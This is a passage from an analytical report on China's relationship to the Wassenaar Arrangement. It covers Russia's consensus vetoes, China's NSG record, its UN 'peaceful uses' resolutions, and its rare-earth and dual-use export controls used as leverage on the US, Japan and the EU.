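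Before describing those contacts, the government endorses a position it attributes to developing countries, that "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and nondiscriminatory agreements" are the best way to deal with proliferation. Wassenaar is not universal, and its members negotiated its list among themselves. Elsewhere in the white paper, the State Council Information Office accuses a handful of countries of restricting technology for developing countries "in the name of nonproliferation" and rejects attempts to replace the UN as the platform for arms control.

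China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had already used nearly the same words about the regimes in *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2024). Their repetition in 2025 suggests a settled position rather than a new signal to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

The government's tone had been a little warmer in 2021, when it offered, in the export control white paper carried by China Daily, to work with other countries to make the regimes "just and open" and to broaden their membership. That could be read as a hint that China wanted to join. By 2025 the government was asking more generally for all states, especially developing ones, to take part in making non-proliferation rules.

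Bromley and Maletta read the 2025 document more hopefully, as recognition that the regimes have an essential role in setting standards. The text supports this reading for the NSG. For Wassenaar, it shows only that China is willing to keep talking, which is much weaker than an interest in membership.

### The Arms Trade Treaty as a comparison

China has changed its mind about an arms agreement before. The Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to control their exports of conventional weapons and forbids sales that they know would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or attacks on civilians. China abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in 2013, although it had played a constructive part in the negotiations, according to an article from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Zhang Chun, a contributor to Zhang, Wu and Kirkham's *China ATT Update*, attributed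 China's reservations to the way the treaty was adopted rather than its substance, and thought China might soon sign. China joined in July 2020.

Critics see China's accession to the Arms Trade Treaty as a public relations exercise. In *How Progressives Enable China's Exploitation of the Arms Trade Treaty*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Bromund and Mosley (2023) argue that China wanted praise at the height of the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States had renounced its signature in 2019, and when China joined, its UN ambassador criticised "a certain country" for walking away from its commitments.

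Bromund and Mosley say that China went on to supply arms to Ethiopia, Myanmar and Venezuela despite those governments' human rights records. They quote a 2022 UN report that called China's jet transfers to Myanmar "a probable violation" of the treaty.

The treaty's supporters took a different view when China joined. Control Arms, which had campaigned for the treaty, saw a chance to make China's export controls more transparent and accountable. The Arms Control Association said China was signalling a commitment to international humanitarian and human rights law. The EU expected China's accession to help prevent illicit trade in weapons.

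These were hopes about what China would do, and the Myanmar transfers count heavily against them. The critics' account of China's motives is weaker. Bromund and Mosley argue that China would never have joined a treaty able to restrain it, so its signature proves the treaty powerless. By that reasoning, no Chinese accession could count as sincere. Their evidence shows that China kept selling weapons to abusive governments, but not whether it would have sold more without the treaty.

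The episode shows that China can drop an objection to an agreement's origins when joining becomes useful. But the treaty was much easier to join than Wassenaar would be. China needed no other party's permission, and the treaty lets governments keep their annual reports from the public. The United States had also backed out of the treaty, so joining made China look better by comparison. Joining Wassenaar would require American consent, and the United States would receive China's reports.

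### An application made to be refused

Members would probably object if China applied, but China could try to use a rejection to its advantage. Its diplomats could tell developing countries that the regime excludes even a state whose control lists closely resemble the regime's own. That complaint would fit China's campaign at the UN for freer access to technology.

The plan has practical weaknesses. Members could leave the application pending for years, as the MTCR did, and China would then have no clear refusal to publicise. Applying would also invite questions about the Chinese goods reaching Russia's arms industry. China can already cite its treatment by the MTCR to accuse export control regimes of discrimination, without applying to another. The 2021 and 2025 white papers' remarks on the regimes do not suggest that Beijing is considering such an application.

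### Copying the list from outside

Staying out lets China borrow the entries it finds useful from the Wassenaar list, as it already does, and leave out any it dislikes. Borrowing entries makes Chinese controls easier for foreign governments and companies to recognise.

Existing members would gain something too. The Vienna diplomat told the South China Morning Post that members want non-members, including China, to apply strong controls so that exporters compete on a "level playing field". If Chinese firms need a licence for the same items as Japanese firms, a sale that Japan blocks is less likely to go to a Chinese firm.

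China criticizes the regimes while borrowing from them and using its own export controls to put pressure on other countries. Maletta and Su of SIPRI report that this is not seen as contradictory inside China. Chinese officials present their controls as a way to protect national security, and describe the restrictions on Japan as a response to its "remilitarization". They use the word "abuse" only for controls that other governments use to hold back peaceful technology.

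For now, China can use the list without reporting to anyone, and Russia blocks many of the additions China would dislike. China would have more reason to apply if Russia stopped blocking them, because it would then need its own veto. Admission to the MTCR would also help by removing the obstacle that Saferworld identified in 2015. A private assurance that Washington would not object would help too, and China would probably want one before it risked another refusal.

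## How a member can block the regime from inside

If China joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, it would get the same veto that Russia has used there since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia's record is one guide to what China could do as a member. Another is China's own record in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which also decides by consensus and which China joined in 2004.

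### What Russia agreed to before the invasion

In December 2021, about two months before Russia invaded Ukraine, all 42 members agreed to add several chip technologies to the control list. Russia could have blocked any of them. *Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls*, a 2022 press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that licenses dual-use exports, lists four of the items agreed that month. One was software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel. Chipmakers need this design for the generations they label 3 nanometres and below. Two more were gallium oxide and diamond, materials for chips that work at higher voltages and temperatures than silicon allows. The fourth was a combustion technology for gas turbines, rockets and hypersonic systems.

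The United States put these controls into force on 15 August 2022. The rule did not single out China, but analysts told the South China Morning Post that China was clearly the target (Che, *Tech war*). Shang Manjun of ICwise, a chip consultancy in Shanghai, called the restriction on design software "a trump card" that Washington had not played before. Russia could have used its veto in 2021 to protect China's chip industry, but it agreed to list technology whose loss analysts thought would hurt China badly.

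None of the four items was chip equipment. Russia was cooperating at the time, but the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that the United States already controlled a wider range of chipmaking equipment, software and technology than the members had agreed on.

### What the plenaries have agreed since

Members have changed the control list at every plenary since the invasion. The table lists the changes that the plenary chairs highlighted alongside what is publicly known to have failed or stalled.

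| Plenary | New controls | Changes to existing entries | Failed or stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Supersonic flight technology, certain submarine motors | High-performance computers, some lasers, satellite navigation jammers | Quantum technology and additive manufacturing still under discussion |
| 2023 | Equipment for making certain electronic components | High-performance electronics, sonar, optical sensors, encryption | US quantum proposals, which Russia reportedly blocked |
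| 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft, technology for making metal alloy powders | Directed energy weapons, coated substrates for chipmaking | Number of changes limited by disputes with Russia |
| 2025 | None highlighted | Lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment; some entries removed | Several additions, because of a Russian veto |

The first plenary after the invasion went better than political tensions suggested it would. Members submitted 105 proposals for the 2022 review, according to Brockmann's SIPRI yearbook chapter, *The multilateral export control regimes*. Brockmann does not say how many they adopted. A low number would not by itself prove obstruction, since members reportedly adopted fewer than half of proposals even before the war.

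Members also made three temporary controls permanent that year. The entries for sub-orbital craft, phone and internet interception technology, and digital investigation tools had carried notes limiting how long they were valid. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) confirmed all three, and members removed the notes. This matters slightly for China because, although a veto cannot remove an ordinary entry, one member can presumably end a control that expires unless members renew it by withholding consent. Russia had that chance nine months into its war in Ukraine, but it let the controls stand.

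The trouble was clearer in 2023, when members could not agree on controls for the main emerging technologies after several years of discussion. Brockmann and Héau write in *The multilateral export control regimes*, the next edition of the same SIPRI chapter, that Russia reportedly blocked American proposals on certain quantum technologies. The Netherlands said it would propose controls on machines for making advanced chips, modelled on the national controls it had announced that March. The Dutch trade minister warned at the same time that consensus was unlikely and that Russia might block the proposal. This is the closest thing on record to a test of the veto on chip equipment controls.

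Yet the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) also announced new controls on equipment for producing "certain electronic components". The chair did not name the components, so it is hard to tell how much the change mattered, but the new controls suggest that Russia was not refusing every proposal about electronics manufacturing.

In the memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the European Commission wrote that the regimes had made few changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour after its attack on Ukraine had made agreement difficult. The Commission had an interest in this account, since it was using the same document to justify adding items to EU law that the Wassenaar Arrangement had not listed. It also gave no figures and discussed several regimes together. But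 its account fits SIPRI's, and nobody has offered a better explanation for why so many proposals from Western governments stalled at once.

Even in 2024, members made some progress on additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, one of the fields in which Brockmann had found them still divided two years earlier. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) lists a new control on technology for making the metal alloy powders that high-performance printers use. Members also clarified the entry on substrates with a crystal layer grown on top, which chipmakers use as a starting material.

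Each year from 2022 to 2024, the Wassenaar Arrangement's chair reported that members "adopted new controls" or "adopted new export controls", but the statement for 2025 has no such line. The chair was giving examples rather than a full list, so members may have added something minor. The omission is consistent with SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, the yearbook summary covering 2025, which reports that a Russian veto prevented consensus on several additions while incremental updates continued.

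No public report of the December 2026 plenary, which was to mark the regime's 30th anniversary, had appeared by 5 December 2026.

### How much of the slowdown is Russia's doing

The Wassenaar chairs' statements make the regime look healthier than it is. The chair issues each statement alone, so Russia's consent is not needed. The NSG and the MTCR publish joint statements, which need consensus, and both groups failed to agree on one in 2022 and again in 2023. Wassenaar chairs also don't report the proposals that members rejected, and their statements for 2022 to 2025 give little sign that two members were at war.

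Some of the delay has causes other than Russia. Brockmann thought in 2022 that members would probably need more time on quantum technology, additive manufacturing and drone jamming regardless of relations with Moscow. Precise technical thresholds are hard to write for a technology that is still changing, and an entry can be out of date by the time governments put it into law. Adding a new technology to the list can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a November 2024 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

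The lack of new members is even weaker evidence against Russia. Wassenaar chairs have reported every year since 2022 that members "reviewed the progress of current membership applications", and nobody has joined since India in 2017. But the Australia Group, which does not include Russia, also admitted nobody between India's entry in 2018 and the end of 2023. The MTCR last admitted a member in 2016 and the NSG in 2013, years before the 2022 invasion.

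The Australia Group, in which Russia has no vote, made modest changes to its control lists in 2022 and 2023. In 2022 it condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, added four marine toxins to its lists and removed cholera toxin. In 2023 it added one chemical precursor and adjusted its control on toxic gas monitors. At Wassenaar, by contrast, several large proposals have failed despite wide support among the members that make the goods. In their June 2026 paper for SIPRI, Bromley and Maletta call Russia's vetoes arguably the most significant challenge facing the regimes.

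The number of changes is therefore a poor measure of the damage. Russia has accepted many technical updates, some of which help exporters by removing obsolete controls, but it has blocked additions in fields such as quantum computing, where the United States and its allies most wanted a common rule. If a member vetoes only a few important items each year, the others still have a list worth keeping, so they have less reason to abandon the regime than if it vetoed everything.

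Russia has a direct interest in which items Wassenaar controls. When Western governments restricted trade with Russia in 2022, they relied partly on the regimes' control lists to decide which dual-use goods to withhold, as Brockmann describes. A new Wassenaar entry could therefore become another item that Russia can't buy, even though Russia is a member.

### Chairs and other appointments

A member can also hold up a regime's work by blocking appointments, which also need consensus. Brockmann and Héau found that by 2023 very few states seemed acceptable to Russia as chairs. Brazil ended up chairing the MTCR and the NSG at overlapping times. Many countries were volunteering, which had not always been the case, but one or a few members kept blocking them. At the end of 2023, the MTCR appeared to have no agreed chair for the following year.

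The Wassenaar Arrangement has had less trouble filling its posts. India chaired it in 2023, a choice Russia could easily accept. But the next three chairs, Italy, Japan and South Korea, had all imposed sanctions on Russia. In 2022 members also agreed that Molnár, a Hungarian diplomat, would run the secretariat. Outsiders can only guess whether Russia has been more relaxed about posts in Vienna or got something in return.

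A difficult member that holds the chair can also act on the regime's behalf. Russia chaired the MTCR when it invaded Ukraine, and it kept making official visits in that role. On 2 and 3 March 2022, about a week after the invasion began, it visited Belarus, which had let Russian troops attack from its territory. It later visited the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam, Mexico and Pakistan. Most other members stopped working with the Russian chair and waited for Switzerland to take over in October, though their technical experts kept meeting.

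### Why the members cannot expel Russia

The Wassenaar Arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member. Like any other collective decision, an expulsion would need the agreement of all 42 members, including the one being expelled. In their CSIS analysis, Altynay Junusova and William Reinsch expect that Russia would neither vote for its own removal nor leave. Reinsch is the former American official who told the Senate in 2000 that some members wanted China to join.

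They give three reasons for Russia to stay: membership supports its international standing, lets it ensure that the regime is not directed against it, and lets it veto proposals that could harm its economic or security interests. Once it joined, China would have the same reasons to stay, and the veto would probably matter most.

Most members regard Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a breach of the arrangement's principles, according to *Multilateral export controls*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank. The paper dates the tensions over military transfers to Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. If a war against a fellow member does not lead to removal, a dispute over chip technology would not either.

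The members could in theory dissolve the arrangement and start a new one without Russia, much as COCOM's members replaced COCOM. Junusova and Reinsch doubt that most governments would find this practical, because many countries' laws rely on the Wassenaar lists. Trying to force Russia out might also drive away other members. So far, governments that want stricter controls have kept the existing regime and added controls on the blocked items to their own laws.

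The regime has no procedure for expelling a member, so a member keeps its vote however it behaves after joining. This ought to make members more careful about whom they admit.

### China and India's application to the NSG

MTCR members have kept China waiting for admission since 2004, and China has helped keep India out of the NSG since 2016.

The NSG was founded in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974. In 1992 the group decided that countries buying reactors, fuel and other specifically nuclear items must accept international safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India could not meet this condition because it has nuclear weapons and has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India. China raised doubts late in the talks but let the exemption through after other reluctant members, including Austria,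 Ireland and New Zealand, had given way.

China has been much firmer about membership. India applied in May 2016 and Pakistan a few days later, though both have stayed outside the treaty. When the group met in Seoul that June, Wang Qun, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, insisted that new members must have signed the treaty. China then proposed that members agree on criteria for all applicants outside the treaty before considering India or Pakistan. Members have never agreed on those criteria.

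India kept lobbying and won President Joe Biden's public support in a June 2023 joint statement with Prime Minister Narendra Modi, but it still was not admitted to the NSG. Brockmann and Héau record that no state had joined the group since 2013.

China says it is defending the treaty rather than quarrelling with India, and this claim has some merit. Adherence to the treaty is one of the NSG's published factors for judging applicants, and according to press reports from 2016, several other members also wanted common criteria.

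But the principle also suits China very well. India is a military rival with a disputed border, and Pakistan is a close partner. A rule that covers both applicants prevents India from joining first and then using its vote to keep Pakistan out. China's reactor sales to Pakistan would also be hard to explain if it cared only about the treaty. China most likely holds a defensible position for mixed reasons, as members of such groups often do.

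### The reactors in Pakistan

China's sales to Pakistan raise a different problem, because China could make them by interpreting a rule in its own favour, without blocking anything.

The 1992 condition on safeguards applies to Pakistan as well as India, and the NSG has never exempted Pakistan. However, the guidelines exempt agreements a supplier made before joining. When China became a member in 2004, it had already built one reactor at Chashma, in Punjab, and had just agreed to supply a second. Other members accepted both.

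Then, around 2010, China confirmed that it would supply a third and a fourth reactor, arguing that an earlier cooperation agreement with Pakistan covered them. The United States replied that China had not mentioned any further reactors when it joined, and that these would need an exemption, which only the whole group could grant. China did not ask for one. The two reactors began producing electricity in 2016 and 2017.

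China later built two much larger reactors near Karachi, of about 1,100 megawatts each, which entered service in 2021 and 2022. Work on another of that size began at Chashma at the end of 2024. An agreement from before 2004 would have to be read very broadly to cover the Chashma reactor, which was begun twenty years later to a design that did not exist when the agreement was made.

China responds that the cooperation is peaceful, complies with its international obligations and takes place under international safeguards. The reactors themselves are under safeguards, and inspectors can visit them, but the NSG's condition covers all of Pakistan's nuclear activities, including those that serve its weapons programme. Chinese officials could reasonably add that the United States had bent the same rule for India. Russia had also stretched it in 2001, when it sent fuel to India's Tarapur power station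 over the objections of most members.

Washington got the group's consent in 2008, but China went ahead without it. The other members could not act against it because any finding against China would have needed China's agreement.

### China's part in updating the NSG's lists

China has been a far less troublesome member on technical questions, as far as outsiders can tell. The group does not publish who proposes or opposes a change, so outsiders cannot check the Chinese government's claim that it takes an active part in revisions. But every change since 2004 has needed China's consent, and the group has continued to make changes.

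In 2022, according to Brockmann, members completed a regular review of the document that explains the group's origins and role. They also made two small corrections to the dual-use list to match the controls on machines for forming centrifuge rotors to the sizes of the centrifuges. In 2023 they added three processes for producing heavy water, which some reactors use, and narrowed the controls on heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite to material intended for reactors.

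This looks like ordinary participation and should count in China's favour. It took place while Russia's war was preventing the same group from agreeing on a public statement. There is no comparable public record of China repeatedly vetoing list additions. Its known obstruction has concerned who may join and whom China may supply.

### How far the two cases carry over

China would probably block fewer proposals than Russia has since 2022. Russia is at war with one member and under sanctions from most of the others, so it has little goodwill left to lose. China sells enormous quantities of goods to the same countries and would have more reason to avoid being seen as obstructive. Even Russia was willing to agree to sensitive additions in 2021, before the war changed its interests.

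That reassurance is weakest for chip equipment. Russia makes few advanced chips and would gain only indirectly from keeping these machines off the list. China wants to buy them more than any other country does, so it has a stronger motive to object to listing them than Russia has ever had, even during the war. A veto could not, however, remove the controls that governments have adopted on their own.

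China's good record on the NSG's lists is little guide to whether it would block controls in Wassenaar, because the NSG additions barely constrain it. China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state with its own reactor industry, and an entry on heavy water does not hold back a major national programme. China is mainly a supplier in the NSG and helps decide what others may buy, whereas in Wassenaar discussions of lithography it would be voting on controls over equipment it buys itself. Its toolmakers would also have a growing interest in those controls as sellers.

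India's application is a better guide, since China had strong interests there and has objected for a decade. The 2008 episode suggests that China doesn't like to object alone. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, it wouldn't have to as long as Russia also objected.

The Pakistan reactors are the hardest case to apply to the Wassenaar Arrangement. The NSG has a rule about whom members may supply, which China could be accused of breaking. Wassenaar leaves the decision on each sale to the exporting government, so China could supply nearly anyone without claiming an exemption. If it disliked part of the list, it could also declare, as Russia and Ukraine have, that it treats the dual-use list only as a reference.

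## How China can weaken the regime without joining

The Wassenaar control list is most useful when governments outside the arrangement follow it and buyers cannot find the same goods elsewhere. China can undermine both conditions without joining, by arguing that the list is unfair, putting pressure on members that restrict exports, and learning to make the listed machines itself. It does all three, though only the fairness argument targets the export control regimes themselves.

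### The "peaceful uses" resolutions

The Wassenaar Arrangement's influence beyond its 42 members depends on other governments choosing to follow its control list. Singapore, Israel and Taiwan, for example, are not members but draw heavily on the list for their own controls. If such governments came to see the list as a way for rich countries to hold others back, they might stop updating their laws to match it, and exporters could more easily route restricted goods through those places.

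Since 2021 China has made that case at the United Nations through a General Assembly resolution, "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses in the Context of International Security". The resolution builds on the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which recognise their parties' right to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. The 2021, 2022 and 2024 versions reaffirm that non-proliferation measures should not hamper this right, and note with concern that national and multilateral export controls are hampering it through "undue" restrictions (Brockmann, Bromley and Maletta, SIPRI backgrounder, 2024).

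In November 2021 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, approved China's draft resolution by 75 votes to 55, a result that the UN meeting record, *First Committee Approves 60 Texts, Rejects 1*, calls narrow. Kristin Huang's South China Morning Post article, *Aukus in sights as UN backs China on peaceful transfers*, reports that the United States was among the opponents and describes the text as Beijing's first arms control resolution. China's representative, Geng Shuang, told delegates that export control mechanisms had begun with good intentions but were "often abused". The full Assembly adopted the resolution that December, and support has since grown.

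| Year | Votes in favour in the Assembly | Notable wording or demands |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | Complaint about undue restrictions, request for states' views |
| 2022 | 94 | Regimes should be "transparent and open to participation by all states" |
| 2024 | 105 | Regimes should be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates" |
| 2026 | No count in China's announcement | Call to avoid restrictions that conflict with a state's international obligations |

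Between 2022 and 2024 China hardened the resolution's criticism of export controls but softened its demands on the regimes. The 2022 version said that undue restrictions "persist". The 2024 version said they were "increasing" and included "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law". But China dropped the demand that the regimes be open to all states, which Wassenaar could not have met while it admitted members by consensus. Fifteen countries that had not supported the resolution in 2022 voted for it in 2024, among them Brazil, Colombia and Botswana, while four earlier supporters abstained or did not vote. The softer language on the regimes may have helped win over some of the fifteen.

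The First Committee approved a fourth version at the end of October 2026, according to *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. The full Assembly adopted it on 4 December, Beijing time. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that it had again passed with a high vote and that building a "technological iron curtain" was unpopular, according to *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. Guo gave no vote count, so it is unclear from the announcement whether support has risen above the 105 votes of 2024.

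Wassenaar Arrangement members have split over the resolution. Russia and South Africa voted for it in 2021, 2022 and 2024, while India and Mexico abstained each time. Argentina abstained in 2022 and voted against it in 2024. A joint reply from the arrangement would need Russia's consent, so Western members are left to answer China individually or through the EU.

### What China asked for in 2022

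The 2021 resolution invited governments to send their views to the UN secretary-general. China's reply, *China's Views and Recommendations on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2022), is its fullest account of the changes it wants. In it, the foreign ministry complained of blacklists, sanctions reaching into third countries and pressure on other governments not to sell to China. It named semiconductors among the fields in which "certain countries" were cutting China off from products and equipment.

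That complaint included the charge that these countries were building "a new COCOM". The ministry accused them of forming "small cliques with allies" to turn unilateral policies into multilateral ones, and urged the regimes' other members to remain on "high alert". It was appealing to governments inside the regimes as well as to developing countries outside them. A member that sells a great deal to China might well prefer that US restrictions remain unilateral.

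The comparison with COCOM has some merit for the matching controls that the United States and a few allies have placed on chip equipment, because China is their main target. It does not fit the Wassenaar Arrangement, where no government can veto another's sale and Russia can block new entries. The ministry quoted with approval the arrangement's commitments not to target any state and not to impede genuine civil trade. It objected to what the United States might turn the regimes into.

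China's proposals ranged from modest to very ambitious. The ministry wanted the regimes to admit "all interested and eligible countries", explain to the UN why they were tightening a control, and seek the views of non-member governments. It suggested yearly committee meetings at the UN General Assembly, a high-level conference every two years and a UN working group. It also proposed exploring a new universal regime under the General Assembly, which could host discussions on "universally applicable export control rules and control lists".

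A universal list would give importing countries a say in which goods others may restrict. That is fairer in one sense, since the restrictions fall on importers. But Wassenaar's 42 members already struggle to reach consensus, and the UN has 193. If the new body voted by majority instead, importers could outvote the few countries that make the most advanced machines, and those countries would most likely ignore the result and keep their national controls.

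Zhang, the Chinese researcher who described an "N-2" rule on chip technology for China, has proposed placing the Wassenaar Arrangement under a UN agency. That would meet China's objection that a closed group writes the list. However, the arrangement's members, including the United States, would have to agree to give up control over admission and the wording of entries, so China could hardly bring this about from outside.

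China's 2024 draft suggested only "formulating guiding principles as appropriate", which SIPRI's Maletta and Su regard as more moderate than China's earlier hints at an alternative to the regimes. Even non-binding UN principles could be useful to Beijing, because an importing government could cite them whenever a Wassenaar member refused a licence.

### The opponents' reply

Western governments answer that the regimes serve everyone, because any country may use their lists and guidance, and because shared standards give suppliers the confidence to sell sensitive goods. Some also argue that there is no evidence that controls measurably hold back economic development. They cite research, summarised by SIPRI, that links export controls to more trade in high technology and dual-use goods. Good controls may increase trade by reassuring suppliers, but countries that already trade a lot in such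 goods also have more reason to adopt controls, so the link is suggestive at best.

An unnamed country, evidently the United States, had said that export controls cover less than one per cent of world trade and that governments refuse only a single-digit percentage of licence applications. China's foreign ministry replied in a 2024 paper, *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"*, that this one per cent consists of the most advanced equipment and technology, and that most of the refused applications come from developing countries.

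The first half of that reply is sound, since an EUV machine matters far more to a chip industry than its share of world trade suggests. The ministry offered no figures for the second half. Refusal rates also exclude sales that exporters never attempt because they expect a refusal. But research on technology transfers finds that suppliers' restrictions are only one obstacle among many, and that sanctions often matter more than export controls.

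China's legal argument is also weaker against Wassenaar than against the other regimes, because the treaties it cites do not cover chip equipment. Even where they apply, they do not require anyone to transfer technology, and they attach conditions to the transfers they encourage.

In some 2024 debates, governments said more or less openly that the resolution was really about Western restrictions on China. They also pointed to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which is meant to let its armed forces benefit from advances in civilian industry. The United States argues that under this policy almost any advanced export to China could reach the military. Both points may be right, but neither explains why a hundred other countries voted for the resolution. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, has complained about undue restrictions at every summit since 1998,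 well before the dispute over chips.

In December 2024 the SIPRI researchers found "few if any indications" that the resolutions had harmed the regimes' substantive work. Many of the countries that supported China at the UN have also accepted Western help in setting up export controls and use the regimes' lists. The researchers worry that such countries could gradually lose interest, especially if regime members keep adding unilateral restrictions. That would hurt Wassenaar more than losing a UN vote, but it is not yet a trend.

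### Controls that follow Chinese goods abroad

China has also developed ways to retaliate against Wassenaar members that restrict exports to it. Under its 2020 Export Control Law and later regulations, China claims authority over some sales between two foreign countries. A company abroad may need Chinese permission to re-export Chinese goods or to sell a product that contains controlled Chinese items. According to Maletta and Su of SIPRI, only the United States had previously made such a claim, and China had strongly criticised it. The American counterpart is the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with US technology.

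China went furthest in October 2025, with rules on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and precision motors. Foreign firms would have needed a Chinese licence to export many products in which controlled Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 per cent or more of the value. China would have reviewed case by case any application connected with logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, advanced memory chips, or the machines for making either, a trade from which other governments were excluding it.

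The main rules never took effect, because China suspended them for a year in November 2025 after Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a trade truce. The United States in turn paused a rule that would have extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. This exchange is the clearest evidence that China can get an American export control paused by threatening a supply that American industry needs.

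The pause was due to expire in November 2026. On 9 November China announced a two-month extension, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that the extension runs to 10 January 2027, while the two governments negotiate a broader trade deal, and also covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. The extension does not lift the licensing requirement that China placed on several rare earths in April 2025.

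Two weeks later China also extended the suspension of its December 2024 ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials, some of which chipmakers use. The ban will stay suspended until 27 January 2027, but a separate ban on dual-use exports to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under China's commerce ministry, told the newspaper that the decision showed "goodwill and flexibility". The extension also keeps Washington under pressure, because China had previously suspended both sets of controls for a year at a time and now has to decide again within weeks.

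### The measures against Japan and Europe

Japan and the EU have felt the same kind of pressure.

| Date | Target | Measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | United States | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and on dual-use goods for military users | Materials ban suspended to 27 January 2027, military ban kept |
| October 2025 | Exporters worldwide | Licences for foreign products containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
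| January 2026 | Japan | Ban on dual-use goods for military users | More Japanese entities listed |
| April 2026 | Seven EU entities | Ban on dual-use goods, including transfers by foreigners | 14 more entities listed later |
| October 2026 | No country named | Draft catalogue adding 40 technologies to export bans and restrictions | Public consultation |

China's commerce ministry cited international non-proliferation obligations and domestic law as the basis for its ban on supplying Japan's military, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The ministry also said it still approved exports for clearly civilian uses. China has since listed individual Japanese companies and barred foreigners from passing Chinese dual-use goods on to them.

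The seven EU entities included FN Herstal, a Belgian firearms maker. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on Adding Seven EU Entities to the Restricted Namelist* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said the entities had sold arms to Taiwan or colluded with it. The ministry had warned the EU beforehand through a bilateral dialogue on export controls, and it said law-abiding European companies need not worry. The direct effect on trade was probably small. But the listing showed other European firms that they could lose access to Chinese components if they sold to Taiwan, even components they bought through a third country.

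Much like Western governments, China says these measures protect national security and keep its goods out of foreign weapons. Wassenaar members also refuse dual-use exports to military users they distrust, so China is not breaking any Wassenaar rule, and such a rule would not bind a non-member anyway.

The timing makes the justification less convincing. Japan did not become a proliferation risk when its prime minister spoke about Taiwan. Suspending a control during tariff talks also makes little sense if its purpose is to keep materials out of weapons. The same objection applies to the United States, which has bargained over its own export controls in those talks. In the summary of a report they wrote with colleagues, Qiao-Franco and Creemers conclude that China built its system mainly for deterrence and coercion in economic warfare, with industrial policy as a secondary benefit.

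The draft catalogue that China published on 16 October 2026 seems mainly intended as industrial policy. It would ban the export of 14 more technologies and restrict another 26, most of them in artificial intelligence and solar power. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the restricted group includes the design of three-dimensional flash memory and of AI chips that place or stack several components in one package. Anything already published or released as open source would be exempt. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it did not target any country.

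The catalogue supports that description better than the Japanese and European listings would. It doesn't single out any buyer, and China has revised it repeatedly since 2001. Chinese analysts told Global Times that the country used to depend on imported technology and now also has its own to protect. This differs from China's position at the UN, where it speaks for countries that need access to foreign technology.

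### Whether pressure on members reaches Vienna

These measures could affect how members apply the Wassenaar list without changing the list itself. A government that fears losing its supply of rare earths may approve the export of a machine it would otherwise have refused. It would then have no refusal to report to the other members, so they might not notice.

China could also use the consensus rule to block a new entry on the control list. It would have to persuade only one of the 42 member governments to object, and it could choose one that depends heavily on Chinese trade. There is no public evidence that China has tried this, and it has little need to while Russia blocks additions.

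A dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia gives some idea of how quickly Chinese pressure can work. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it powers over the company, which is Chinese-owned but based in the Netherlands. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers warned that they would run out of basic chips. The Dutch suspended the order in November, saying that talks with China had been constructive. The case had nothing to do with Wassenaar, but Dutch ministers will remember it when they next consider restricting ASML's sales to China.

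Pressure can also backfire. European importers surveyed in 2025 complained of slow, unclear licensing and of Chinese officials asking for photographs of their production lines. Such experiences encourage companies to find other suppliers, which would reduce China's leverage over time. Qiao-Franco and colleagues urge European governments to find other sources of critical minerals and to improve their ability to retaliate. But replacing Chinese rare earths will take years, and until then the threat remains credible.

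### When China makes the machines itself

The third way China can weaken the controls is by making them pointless. The more good machines Chinese firms can supply, the stronger the foreign availability argument against controlling such machines elsewhere.

That argument has already worked for etching machines. American toolmakers asked the US Commerce Department to review its controls on plasma etching equipment, and in 2015 the department found that comparable machines were available in China, where AMEC made them. The department tests whether foreign products match the controlled item in quality and whether suppliers can deliver enough of them to make the control ineffective. The corresponding entry later came off the Wassenaar list as well.

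The relief lasted only until 2022, when the United States began putting new controls on advanced etching tools under its own law, even though AMEC had improved in the meantime. Foreign availability can therefore help to remove an item from the agreed list, but a determined government can still control that item on its own. A single member could also have blocked the removal.

Since then Chinese toolmakers have advanced at very different speeds.

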